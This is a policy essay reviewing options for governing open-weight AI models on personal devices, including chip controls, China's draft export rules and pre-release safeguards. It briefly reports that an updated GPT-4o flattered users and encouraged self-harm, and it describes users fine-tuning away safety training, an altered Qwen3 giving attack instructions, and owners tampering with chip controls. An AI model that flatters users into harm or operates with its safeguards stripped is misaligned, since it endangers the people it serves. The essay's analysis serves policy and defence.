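In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that governments should let weights circulate widely and build safeguards into the hardware that runs them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is concerned about countries with few AI chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer graphics processors. Countries without this hardware cannot train large models, but they can download small ones and adapt them on ordinary servers. If governments restrict the weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to foreign cloud services, unapproved tools and smuggled chips, which are harder for regulators to monitor.

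The evidence for this shift is rather indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling was a response to export controls on chips, and the survey covered employers' bans on public AI tools, so neither shows what people do when a government restricts model weights.

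Gomes proposes three initial rules for hardware that can attest. Training runs above a certain size would have to produce a signed record of the computation and the chips involved. The most capable models could run only as registered copies tied to particular hardware, so that nobody could duplicate them without permission. Chips would also have to report regularly that they were following the rules, and lose some capability if they missed a report.

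An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would check these records. It would carry out scheduled reviews and investigate further if a site's computing patterns did not match what its operator had declared. An operator that broke the rules would first have to fix the problem. If it did not, the agency could suspend its certification and eventually refer the case to a multilateral enforcement body. Individual states would decide on any export controls, because the agency, like the IAEA, would have no power to impose them.

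The rule on registered copies is hard to reconcile with open weights, because anyone can copy them to a chip that does not attest. Attestation can prove that a cooperative operator is running a registered copy, but not that no other copies exist. The first two rules would not apply to small models at all, even though those are the models that countries without advanced chips can run. The scheme would be more useful for companies that run large models on their own servers, because their data-centre chips could carry the necessary hardware and no cloud provider oversees these companies.

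### Devices already sold, and owners who tamper

New chip designs would not affect the billions of phones and PCs that people already own. Gomes replies that rules for new hardware can still work because old hardware eventually wears out. The phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals also allowed long transitions. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. That estimate is for specialised AI chips, and consumer devices would probably take longer.

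The comparison with leaded petrol is also weaker for computers. An old laptop can run a more capable model whenever someone publishes one that fits in its memory, whereas a better fuel does not make an old car more polluting. Small models do not need specialised AI chips either. In one test that Gomes cites, a model with 1.5 billion parameters produced about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per second on an ordinary processor. Controls on AI accelerators alone would still let people run such models on the rest of the machine.

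An owner can also attack a chip in private for as long as they like. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for weaknesses in software, which existing security methods can address in principle. Well-funded criminals could buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use or disrupts its licence checks with sudden changes in voltage. A state could edit the circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost even a state too much, so it would do better to plant a weakness in the chips at the factory. Ansari therefore thinks governance hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and to leave evidence that inspectors can find if a state cheats.

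Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test random samples of new chips. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into the supply and inspectors tested one chip in every thousand, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.

These defences work less well for small devices. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare its chips with a registry, but few people would accept such visits at home. One person who finds a software flaw can publish a tool that lets everyone else exploit it. A malicious user who wants to run a public model only has to defeat the controls on one machine, or find an older machine that has none.

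### Chips from outside the scheme

Controls on one company's chips are of limited use if buyers can get similar chips without controls. Experts disagree about how soon China could supply such chips. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is still generations behind in key areas, and another that some Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. Very strict controls could speed up China's progress by giving it more reason to develop its own chips.

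Gomes would offer manufacturers an incentive to join. Governments could relax export restrictions on chips with certified safety features, so their makers could reach more customers. Common international rules would also save companies from meeting different requirements in each country. These incentives might persuade Nvidia, which wants to sell abroad, but they offer much less to a Chinese company that sells mainly at home, or to a government that wants its own supply in case the United States cuts it off.

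### Privacy, and power over other people's computers

A chip that reports on its work could take away the privacy that draws many people to local inference. FlexHEG is meant to limit this loss by encrypting records and revealing only general conclusions. A licence check can reveal even less, since the authority only has to know that a particular chip is requesting permission to keep running. But a location check on a phone shows roughly where its owner is. Ansari finds that privacy protections always weaken verification somewhat, and thinks better engineering cannot remove this tension.

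The power to switch chips off is more worrying, because whoever holds it could use it for other purposes. Gomes cites a warning that governments could shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies they disfavoured. Even allies of the United States might avoid chips that another government could disable. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that China objected in July, when Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the defence bill.

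Gomes would require several governments to approve any use of these powers and every action to be recorded in a log open to independent audit. The rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats on the oversight body. Aarne and Petrie suggest a technical safeguard for blocs that do not trust each other. Each bloc would supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. In their example, the cost rises from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

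Such arrangements might be acceptable for a few thousand data centres that governments already regard as strategic. A system that could disable phones and laptops would affect almost everyone, and the governments sharing control of it could still agree to misuse it.

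## The view that control should fall on model weights before release

Controls built into chips do little about a model that anyone can download and run on older hardware. A third group would therefore impose controls before release, while the developer still holds the only copy of the weights and a government has one company to deal with. After publication, the government would have to find every phone, PC and server with a copy.

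*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on the company's own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face could make the model harder to get by removing the file, but people could still use and share the copies they have.

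Users can also undo most of what a developer does to make an open model safe. If the developer supplies a separate program that filters harmful requests, users can leave it out. They can also fine-tune away the model's safety training, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

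Closed models give a short warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A government that first learns of a dangerous capability from a closed model may have only that long to decide what to do about open ones.

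### What export controls can still reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chokepoints are places a technology has to pass through to reach its users.

Publication is the most obvious place to apply control, because a government can require a licence before a developer posts weights online or sends them to a foreign customer. It can also restrict the chips and services the developer needs to train its next model. After publication, it can still put conditions on cloud companies that host the model, but none of these measures affects a copy already on someone's laptop.

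Khawam has also proposed measures against Chinese companies that use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A critical article in Lawfare describes the proposal as sanctions that would escalate in phases. The article objects that such penalties restrict what Chinese developers can obtain without changing their reasons for publishing. Chinese cities were meanwhile competing to reward AI companies, and Beijing was giving out vouchers for computing time.

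The history of export controls also gives some reason for doubt. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption is one example. Weights are unusual, though, because very few organisations can produce the best ones, so a government at least knows whom to watch before publication.

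### China's draft export rules

China has gone furthest towards controlling models at the point of release. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (Announcement No. 48; 商务部, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

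A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine analysis:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

Separate tests cover training data. A model trained on what China classes as "important data" would be restricted, and one trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would be prohibited. 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary, says these tests apply to models of any size.

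The draft is much gentler on open-weight releases than these tests suggest. It leaves out technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would amount to approval on filing. In its answers to reporters, in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry also says that installing a restricted model on a customer's premises abroad would count as an export, but selling access to the same model over the internet would not, nor would "lightweight" deployment on users' devices.

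荣 applies the tests to particular models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so its developer could not rely on the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but 荣 puts it in the world's top ten. Its weights are already public, so the rules would make no practical difference to it.

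From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology. The requirement covers selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of its Chinese owner to a foreign owner. Companies must decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them.

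From registration, the ministry mainly learns who is exporting what, to whom, for what purpose and at roughly what price. These details suit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient. The main items on the ministry's list do not include a safety test, so officials can know about a release without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

A week after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. The duty has therefore not stopped leading developers from publishing. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed the draft since comments closed on 15 November.

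The draft also serves purposes other than safety. 荣 connects it to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta, which Chinese authorities blocked in April 2026. The commerce ministry mentions keeping tools for writing malicious code away from criminals and other non-state groups, but it also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to protect a commercial lead, but a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model appears.

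### Whether a phone-sized model would need a licence

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 4 billion parameters for phones and another with 30 billion for PCs, each on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the phone model needs

6 × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (20 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

| Test in the Chinese draft | Phone model | PC model |
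|---|---|---|
| At least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | No: about 1/200 of the limit | No: about 1/28 of the limit |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | No: 1/500 of the limit | No: about 1/67 of the limit |
| Among the world's ten most capable models | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Trained on "important data" | Restricted if so | Restricted if so |

The company could export either model without a licence unless it used sensitive data. The parameter test could hardly apply to a model for small devices, because even at four bits per weight, 2 trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, far more memory than a phone or ordinary PC has.

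Some of the draft's other entries do not depend on model size. For example, an agent would be restricted if it could choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time and combine three or more of them equally reliably. A small model might do this within a few years. The prohibited list also includes technology for generating malicious code with AI, an entry that might cover a small model built for that purpose.

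The exemption for lightweight deployment is harder to reconcile with controlling weights before they spread. A company could apparently put a slimmed-down version of a restricted model on devices abroad without a licence. Each device would then hold a copy of the weights, which a skilled owner might be able to extract.

Fixed thresholds also cover less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in five years, slightly less than training the phone model in the example. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a model that small may not be able to store all the information the larger one holds. Still, the altered image models that Casper and colleagues describe show that models far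 below these thresholds can cause serious harm.

Supporters can reply that a limit on large models also indirectly limits the models that run on small devices. Developers often make good small models by distilling large ones, and anyone can do this with a large model whose weights are public. Delaying the release of a large model may therefore delay the small models distilled from it.

### The American rule that left out published weights

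The United States first tried to control weights, in a narrower way, in January 2025, when the Biden administration created export classification 4E091 as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As a Just Security article on open-source AI notes, it applied only to closed models.

The rule mainly aimed to keep developers from sending secret weights abroad, or to make theft harder. Once a model was published, the rule no longer applied, however dangerous the model was. This exemption followed existing American export law, which already excluded much publicly available software and information. The Chinese draft would set its threshold at the same number of operations, but a developer would still have to file for a licence before publishing a new model above it. Chinese officials could therefore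 intervene before publication, as American officials could not, although the promise of automatic approval suggests they would seldom do so.

The American rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's models applied export controls to AI models again, but those models ran on the company's servers and their weights were not public.

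### The American debate over Chinese models

By the summer of 2026 the most capable open-weight models were mostly Chinese. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and that the model was within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures. American rules on releasing weights would not have applied to Moonshot, so the debate in Washington turned to what could be done about foreign developers.

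Both governments seemed ready to tighten their rules that month. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the Trump administration to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Being listed could make it harder for a company to train its next model, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading a model it had already released.

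Chinese policy was also divided between openness and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both open source and AI that is secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. The October draft leans towards openness for now. Compliance Week nonetheless describes how China might restrict its most powerful models, beginning with tests by trusted institutions and then offering monitored access instead of downloads.

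Some American commentators would rather compete with Chinese models than try to block them. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that China will otherwise dominate their use worldwide. An article in Just Security about American technology strategy points out that Chinese firms have kept releasing open models despite American chip controls. Better American models might win over businesses that want a reliable product, but malicious users would still choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

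An article in Tech Policy Press argues that all companies developing models should have to reduce a model's foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not they plan to publish its weights. It concedes that some of the most disturbing incidents so far involved agents running on closed models. Developers of open models would find it much harder to comply, because they cannot rely on monitoring or later corrections.

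### What developers can do before release

Any protection meant to last on a user's device has to be part of the weights. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer and describe research on safety tools for these models as limited.

The best-developed approach is to filter the training data. A developer uses software to find and remove documents on subjects such as dangerous biology, so the model never learns the material. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training and are hard to change afterwards. Several studies from 2025 found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although one found that it did not work for gpt-oss.

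Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering explain the difference. They cannot easily check, because developers often do not say how much data they removed or how much compute they used. Results also depend on the type of harm. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for niche scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. It may help little in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

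The compute needed to filter dangerous documents out of training data is a smaller obstacle. A filter that O'Brien and others built in 2025 used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering is harder across many languages, and a model might still infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. A user could also give the model the documents that were filtered out.

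Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. For example, a developer can imitate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, then adjust the original so that the same attack works less well. Unlearning, a related method, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from the model. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make the attack expensive. This might deter a casual user with one graphics card, but probably not a well-funded group.

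Developers can also test modified versions of a model before publishing it. A normal safety test might show only that the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. For an open model, the developer needs to know what it can do after someone has fine-tuned it to comply. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary to judge the real risk of a release. 玉渊谭天 argues that a government or research institute can assess a model's safety without the tens of thousands of chips needed to train it, which makes independent testing before release more practical. However, a test covers only the attacks that the testers try, and someone may find a cheaper one after publication.

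Staged release gives developers more time to find problems, including unexpected uses, while they can still change their plans. They might first offer the model through their own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing serious goes wrong. Staging is the only one of these measures that keeps recall possible until the weights are made public or a trusted recipient leaks them.

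### Free speech

Requiring permission to publish model weights raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

The closest precedent is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge in the 1990s to a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption software. A panel of federal judges ruled in 1999 that source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A court might treat weights differently, since nobody can read billions of them the way programmers read source code to understand how a program works.

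Licensing can still be lawful if it has strict limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to take any ban to court themselves, and to carry the burden of proof. A licence for weights could similarly set a short deadline for the government and give the developer a prompt hearing. But thorough tests of modified versions may take longer than a court would allow, and officials may have trouble proving that an unreleased model is dangerous.

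Just Security's article on open-source AI objects to export controls on open models on more practical grounds. It argues that models would get past the controls, which would also disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It instead proposes assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release. This would still be control before publication, but based on what a model can do rather than who might receive it.

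### Developers in other countries

If one country restricts publication, users may turn to models from another. An article in Lawfare reports that the day after the June directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use it. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

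These events show that alternatives were available, but they hardly show that the directive caused them, since neither Z.ai nor Rio could have prepared a model in a day or two. The directive also affected hosted models, so it is only indirect evidence of what a ban on publishing weights would do.

The objection is still strong, because a control on release works only if every developer with a comparable model follows it, and open developers are only months behind the leaders. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. An American ban could remove files from American websites, but people could still get them from foreign sites or from each other.

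Supporters can point out that few companies can train models near the frontier, and most of those are in the United States or China. Agreement between the two governments would therefore cover most of the models that matter. China's draft shows that its officials are willing to use the same kind of legal tool, but not that they would refuse a release because of its risks to other countries. Without an agreement, a restriction may gain only the few months that another developer needs to catch up, which is useful if defenders have a specific problem to fix in that time.

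### Countries with few data centres

People in countries with little computing infrastructure would lose more from restrictions than people who can easily use cloud services. As Gomes argues, these countries can download and adapt models they could never afford to train. Compliance Week calls open weights China's most successful way of distributing AI globally, especially in the Global South.

Limits on the largest models would affect these users less than a general ban would. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs expensive servers, while the small models that run on phones and ordinary PCs fall far below the Chinese thresholds. The draft also provides for easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China supports. But a country that wants a strong model for its hospitals or universities might no longer be able to download the best one.

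Free weights can create a different kind of dependence. Sharma, who compares China's approach to Huawei's earlier expansion in telecoms, says companies give the model away, sell the services around it, and keep customers reliant on them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also expect the spread of Chinese models to change which countries rely on whose technology. They advise governments to study how people use the models before making policy.

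Users with few alternatives, though, benefit from the fact that nobody can recall the weights. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, Rio de Janeiro could keep running the one it has. A licence that let governments withdraw models would take away that security, even if officials used that power only against dangerous ones.

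## The view that rules should govern uses and harms, not computing power

A fourth group would regulate what people do with phones, PCs and published weights, rather than the devices and weights themselves. On this view, a model on a home PC should be treated like any other program, and the law should intervene when its owner uses it to harm somebody else. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether someone commits it by telephone or with a language model.

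### Local AI as ordinary computing

*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) takes the most radical position, denying that AI is a separate technology. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues that AI consists of devices, networks, data and software, and that its uses are too varied for anyone to draw a clear line between them and the rest of computing. A government that tries to govern AI therefore ends up trying to govern chips, cloud services, software and the internet all at once. Mueller adds that every problem now blamed on AI had already come up as the internet and other kinds of computing developed.

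A 2025 article by Mueller in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* applies this reasoning to a worldwide pause in AI development. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes the main passage. Mueller argues that every government and computer company would have to take part, that rival states would not open their best technology to each other's inspectors, and that nobody could force a large state to comply. A pause that worked would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

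This is a good argument against extending controls to everyone's PC, where one processor may run a model, a game and tax software, but a weaker one against inspecting data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues separates the two by leaving clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, although most local inference falls below that threshold.

Controls on local AI could also put its benefits at risk. Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Local AI Governance* that medical researchers have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports. Lawyers who use a cloud service risk losing the legal privilege that protects their clients' communications, because the provider may log what they type. Cloud filters can also block legitimate requests about education or political organising.

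### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

Even people who want to regulate AI itself may doubt that compute is the right thing to measure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that training compute is a poor indicator of a model's risk, and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in how such rules turn out. Cohere drew on the essay in its advice to policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

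A count of training operations measures how much arithmetic a developer did, but not the properties of the resulting model. A threshold based on this count treats two models alike if they took the same number of operations, even if only one had safety training. A user can also give a finished model a search tool or a long document full of sensitive biological data, which may make it more dangerous without adding to the count.

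Thresholds for particular subjects have similar problems. By 2024 a biological model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the American limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations sixfold, but it was not clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that limit by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

The relationship between compute and capability is unstable because small models keep improving. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Researchers also cannot predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill, although they can predict fairly well how more compute will improve its guesses about the next word in a text.

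Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a ranking. Each year, regulators would score new models on an index that combines compute with tests for specific dangers, and examine the top 5 to 10% closely. The European Union similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so that the line moves as wages rise. China's draft export rules would also use a relative test, restricting models among the world's ten most capable.

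Later events strongly supported Hooker's point about compute used after training. Within months, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, writes that many existing thresholds would have missed such reasoning models even though they were plainly at the frontier. The warning about small models also gained support in early 2025, when DeepSeek distilled its large R1 model into smaller ones that fit on a PC. Ansari notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

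Hooker also suspected that the next big gain in efficiency would require something other than today's deep neural networks. That has less support so far, since the reasoning models were language models with extra training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, which supports the case for watching data centres. Both sides can be right, because training compute may predict fairly well where a dangerous capability first appears but poorly where it is a few years later, which is what matters for local inference.

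Defenders of compute thresholds make modest claims for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls them one tool among many and recommends more research on combining them with tests of what models can do.

Not everyone who rejects compute as a measure wants to regulate uses instead. Ball thinks rules about uses can easily become onerous and would be insufficient even if well designed, and would prefer oversight of the companies that build the most advanced models. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies licensed by the government would certify companies that volunteered, and certification would protect those companies from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball admits that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, so the scheme would help little once a model's weights were on a home PC.

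### Safeguards that the user controls

A cloud provider can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and fix weaknesses as they appear. On a home PC, the only safeguard certain to be present is the model's safety training, which the owner can remove by fine-tuning. Sokhansanj describes one experiment in which this took 100 examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card.

Sokhansanj also tried a few harmful requests on cloud services and on models running on a MacBook. The cloud services refused to write false information about an election, except for Mistral's chatbot, which wrote some about an American election but not a French one. The local models generally complied. Most of them did not answer a request for violent content, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 altered to remove its safeguards gave instructions for attacks on buildings. Sokhansanj does not present this as a rigorous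 test, but it suggests that some local models refuse the worst requests unless someone has modified them.

Legal safeguards have also depended on the cloud. Some developers publish models under licences that forbid using them for misinformation or impersonation, but copyright may not cover weights, because no human wrote them. A provider usually enforces its terms by cutting off the customer's access, which it can't do once the customer has downloaded the model. The European Union and China require labels on AI-generated content, but users can remove the labels with software.

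### Sokhansanj's proposals on a home PC

Sokhansanj proposes giving people reasons to adopt safeguards voluntarily rather than forcing safeguards onto private machines, which would require monitoring people's computers and violate their rights.

The measure closest to the user is a configurable safe computing environment, which Sokhansanj calls an "ethical runtime environment". It would run the model in a closed-off area, much as a phone runs an app, and the owner would set the limits. A parent could restrict what a child can ask, and a therapist could block content that might harm patients. If the model crossed a limit, the software would stop it until the user gave express permission to continue, though anyone who wanted harmful output could switch the software off. Owners would benefit from installing it because it would also detect a model file that an attacker had tampered with. It would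 need to be easy to use, take up little memory and work with the programs people already use to run models.

Provenance tracking would label a picture, recording or text with a record of its origin. On a home PC, an image generator could add this label automatically, following a standard written by open-source developers and enforced through reputation and peer review. Journalists and artists might use it to prove authorship, and Sokhansanj suggests that governments or charities could fund payments for properly labelled AI content. Fraudsters would leave the label off, so viewers could infer very little from a missing label unless nearly all honest creators used one.

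Open-source developers could also watch for dangerous projects before a model reaches anyone's PC. Projects' code, training data and error reports are often public, and software can scan them for warning signs. Reviewers could certify responsible projects, and home users would see a certificate or a warning before downloading. Developers would take part to protect their reputations, provided that they ran the system themselves and did not see it as surveillance. The system would not detect changes made in private, and a warning would not stop people from downloading a model. Even after Hugging Face removed a model trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, people could still download it elsewhere.

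Sokhansanj proposes making the rules through polycentric governance, an idea taken from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on climate change. Many bodies would set rules, each at its own level, and copy what worked elsewhere. A doctor who used a local model at home might follow a medical association's rules, a teacher might follow an education body's, and both would accept the terms of the site that supplied the model. Professionals would have a reason to comply if their colleagues expected it. A hobbyist outside these bodies would have much less reason, and Sokhansanj concedes that malicious users could choose whichever body had the weakest rules.

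Legal safe harbours could strengthen these incentives. A developer who tested a model, documented its risks and took reasonable precautions would be protected from lawsuits over harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A home user who followed the developer's safety guidelines could get the same protection. Ohio already offers something similar to organisations with reasonable cybersecurity, though critics say such laws mainly give powerful companies immunity. Safe harbours would probably matter most to small developers with reputations and assets to lose. They would do little to influence anonymous users who do not expect anyone to trace the harm to them.

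These measures could make local AI safer for people who want to use it responsibly, probably the great majority. Society has to stop the others by protecting the people they target.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, ask what can be done if a capability has already spread. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops a model, it becomes available, a person uses it in a harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy addresses the first two steps. Adaptation addresses the rest, in three ways:

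- avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt;
- defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed;
- remedy limits the damage after one succeeds.

Voice-cloning fraud shows how rules on uses and harms might work. Suppose a fraudster uses a model on a home PC to clone a woman's voice from an online video. He rings her father, says in her voice that she has been arrested, and asks for $40,000.

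Avoidance could begin with the telephone network. The phone company that originates a call could vouch for the caller's number with a digital signature, and other networks could block unsigned calls, so the fraudster could not pretend to ring from the daughter's phone. A credible threat of prosecution would also deter some people. For scams that begin with an advertisement, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) describes the SCAM Act, a bill in Congress that would make online platforms verify who their advertisers are.

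If the call gets through, the father can hang up and ring his daughter's usual number. His bank could hold any unusually large payment to a new recipient for a day and ask him about it. If he has already paid, the receiving bank could freeze the money and the banks could refund him.

Three imperfect measures can together greatly reduce losses, because each reduces what the previous one left. Suppose 1,000 such calls would each have taken $40,000, for a total of $40 million. If the networks block half, and families and banks stop 60% of the rest, 200 succeed and take $8 million. If the banks then recover half of that, victims lose $4 million, a tenth of the original sum. These percentages are invented for illustration.

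None of these measures requires anyone to know where a model ran, or whether one was used, which is a large advantage when so much fraud doesn't involve AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the bureau's annual cybercrime figures, puts total losses in 2025 at $20.9 billion. Americans reported 22,364 cases related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total and $40,000 per case. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that older adults lost $352 million of that $893 million. The true AI share is probably higher, because many victims cannot tell that a voice or message was synthetic. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

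Adaptation also has drawbacks. Holding payments delays honest customers, and a fraudster can ask for cash or cryptocurrency instead of a bank transfer. Ball also warns that software can be copied without limit, so attackers can increase their attacks until they overwhelm society's defences. A bank that can check a hundred suspicious payments a day may not manage ten thousand, although a campaign that large would also need more computing power.

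### Harms that nobody can undo

Some common harms cannot be undone in the way that lost money can be refunded. Bernardi and colleagues mention fake sexual images of real people and AI-generated child abuse material. Police can prosecute the maker and websites can remove copies, but the victim cannot be sure that every copy is gone. Society therefore cannot always safely wait for a common harm to happen before responding.

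The objection is much more serious for rare catastrophes. Suppose the first two layers in the fraud example, which stopped 80% of attempts, were the only protection against engineered pathogens. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. To keep that chance below 1%, the defences would have to stop roughly 99.9% of attempts. A refund or a prison sentence would come too late to prevent the harm. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that even a brief failure by society to act in time may make some damage permanent.

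Supporters can reply that adaptation can begin before harm occurs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, can catch an attacker whatever computer they used to design a pathogen. For cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power and practice in restarting the grid. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and also recommend safety tests and staged release.

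Mueller instead doubts that the catastrophes will happen, and in *The Myth of AGI* attributes fears of artificial general intelligence (a system with the full range of human mental abilities) to three related fallacies. This does not answer the concern about pathogens, because a person could misuse a narrow biological model without any machine becoming generally intelligent. The Internet Governance Project accepts that AI's ability to find software flaws creates real risks for anyone who uses software.

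A stronger reply is that the alternatives may not work on small devices either. If a dangerous model already runs on ordinary PCs, limits on data centres also come too late, and searching everyone's machines would be intrusive and unreliable. Governments would then have to rely on protecting the targets, even if that protection is imperfect. They have good reason to start early, because banks, hospitals and laboratories may need longer to install new safeguards than people need to download a model.

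## How capable a model a small device can run

The sooner ordinary hardware can run a dangerous model, the less time banks, hospitals and laboratories have to prepare. Whether a device can run one depends largely on how much memory it has and how fast its processor can read that memory.

### Memory and speed

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the device's memory. If a model has *P* parameters and stores each one in *b* bits, the weights take up

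memory in bytes = *P* × *b* / 8

because a byte is eight bits. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, and people who run models at home commonly reduce this to about four.

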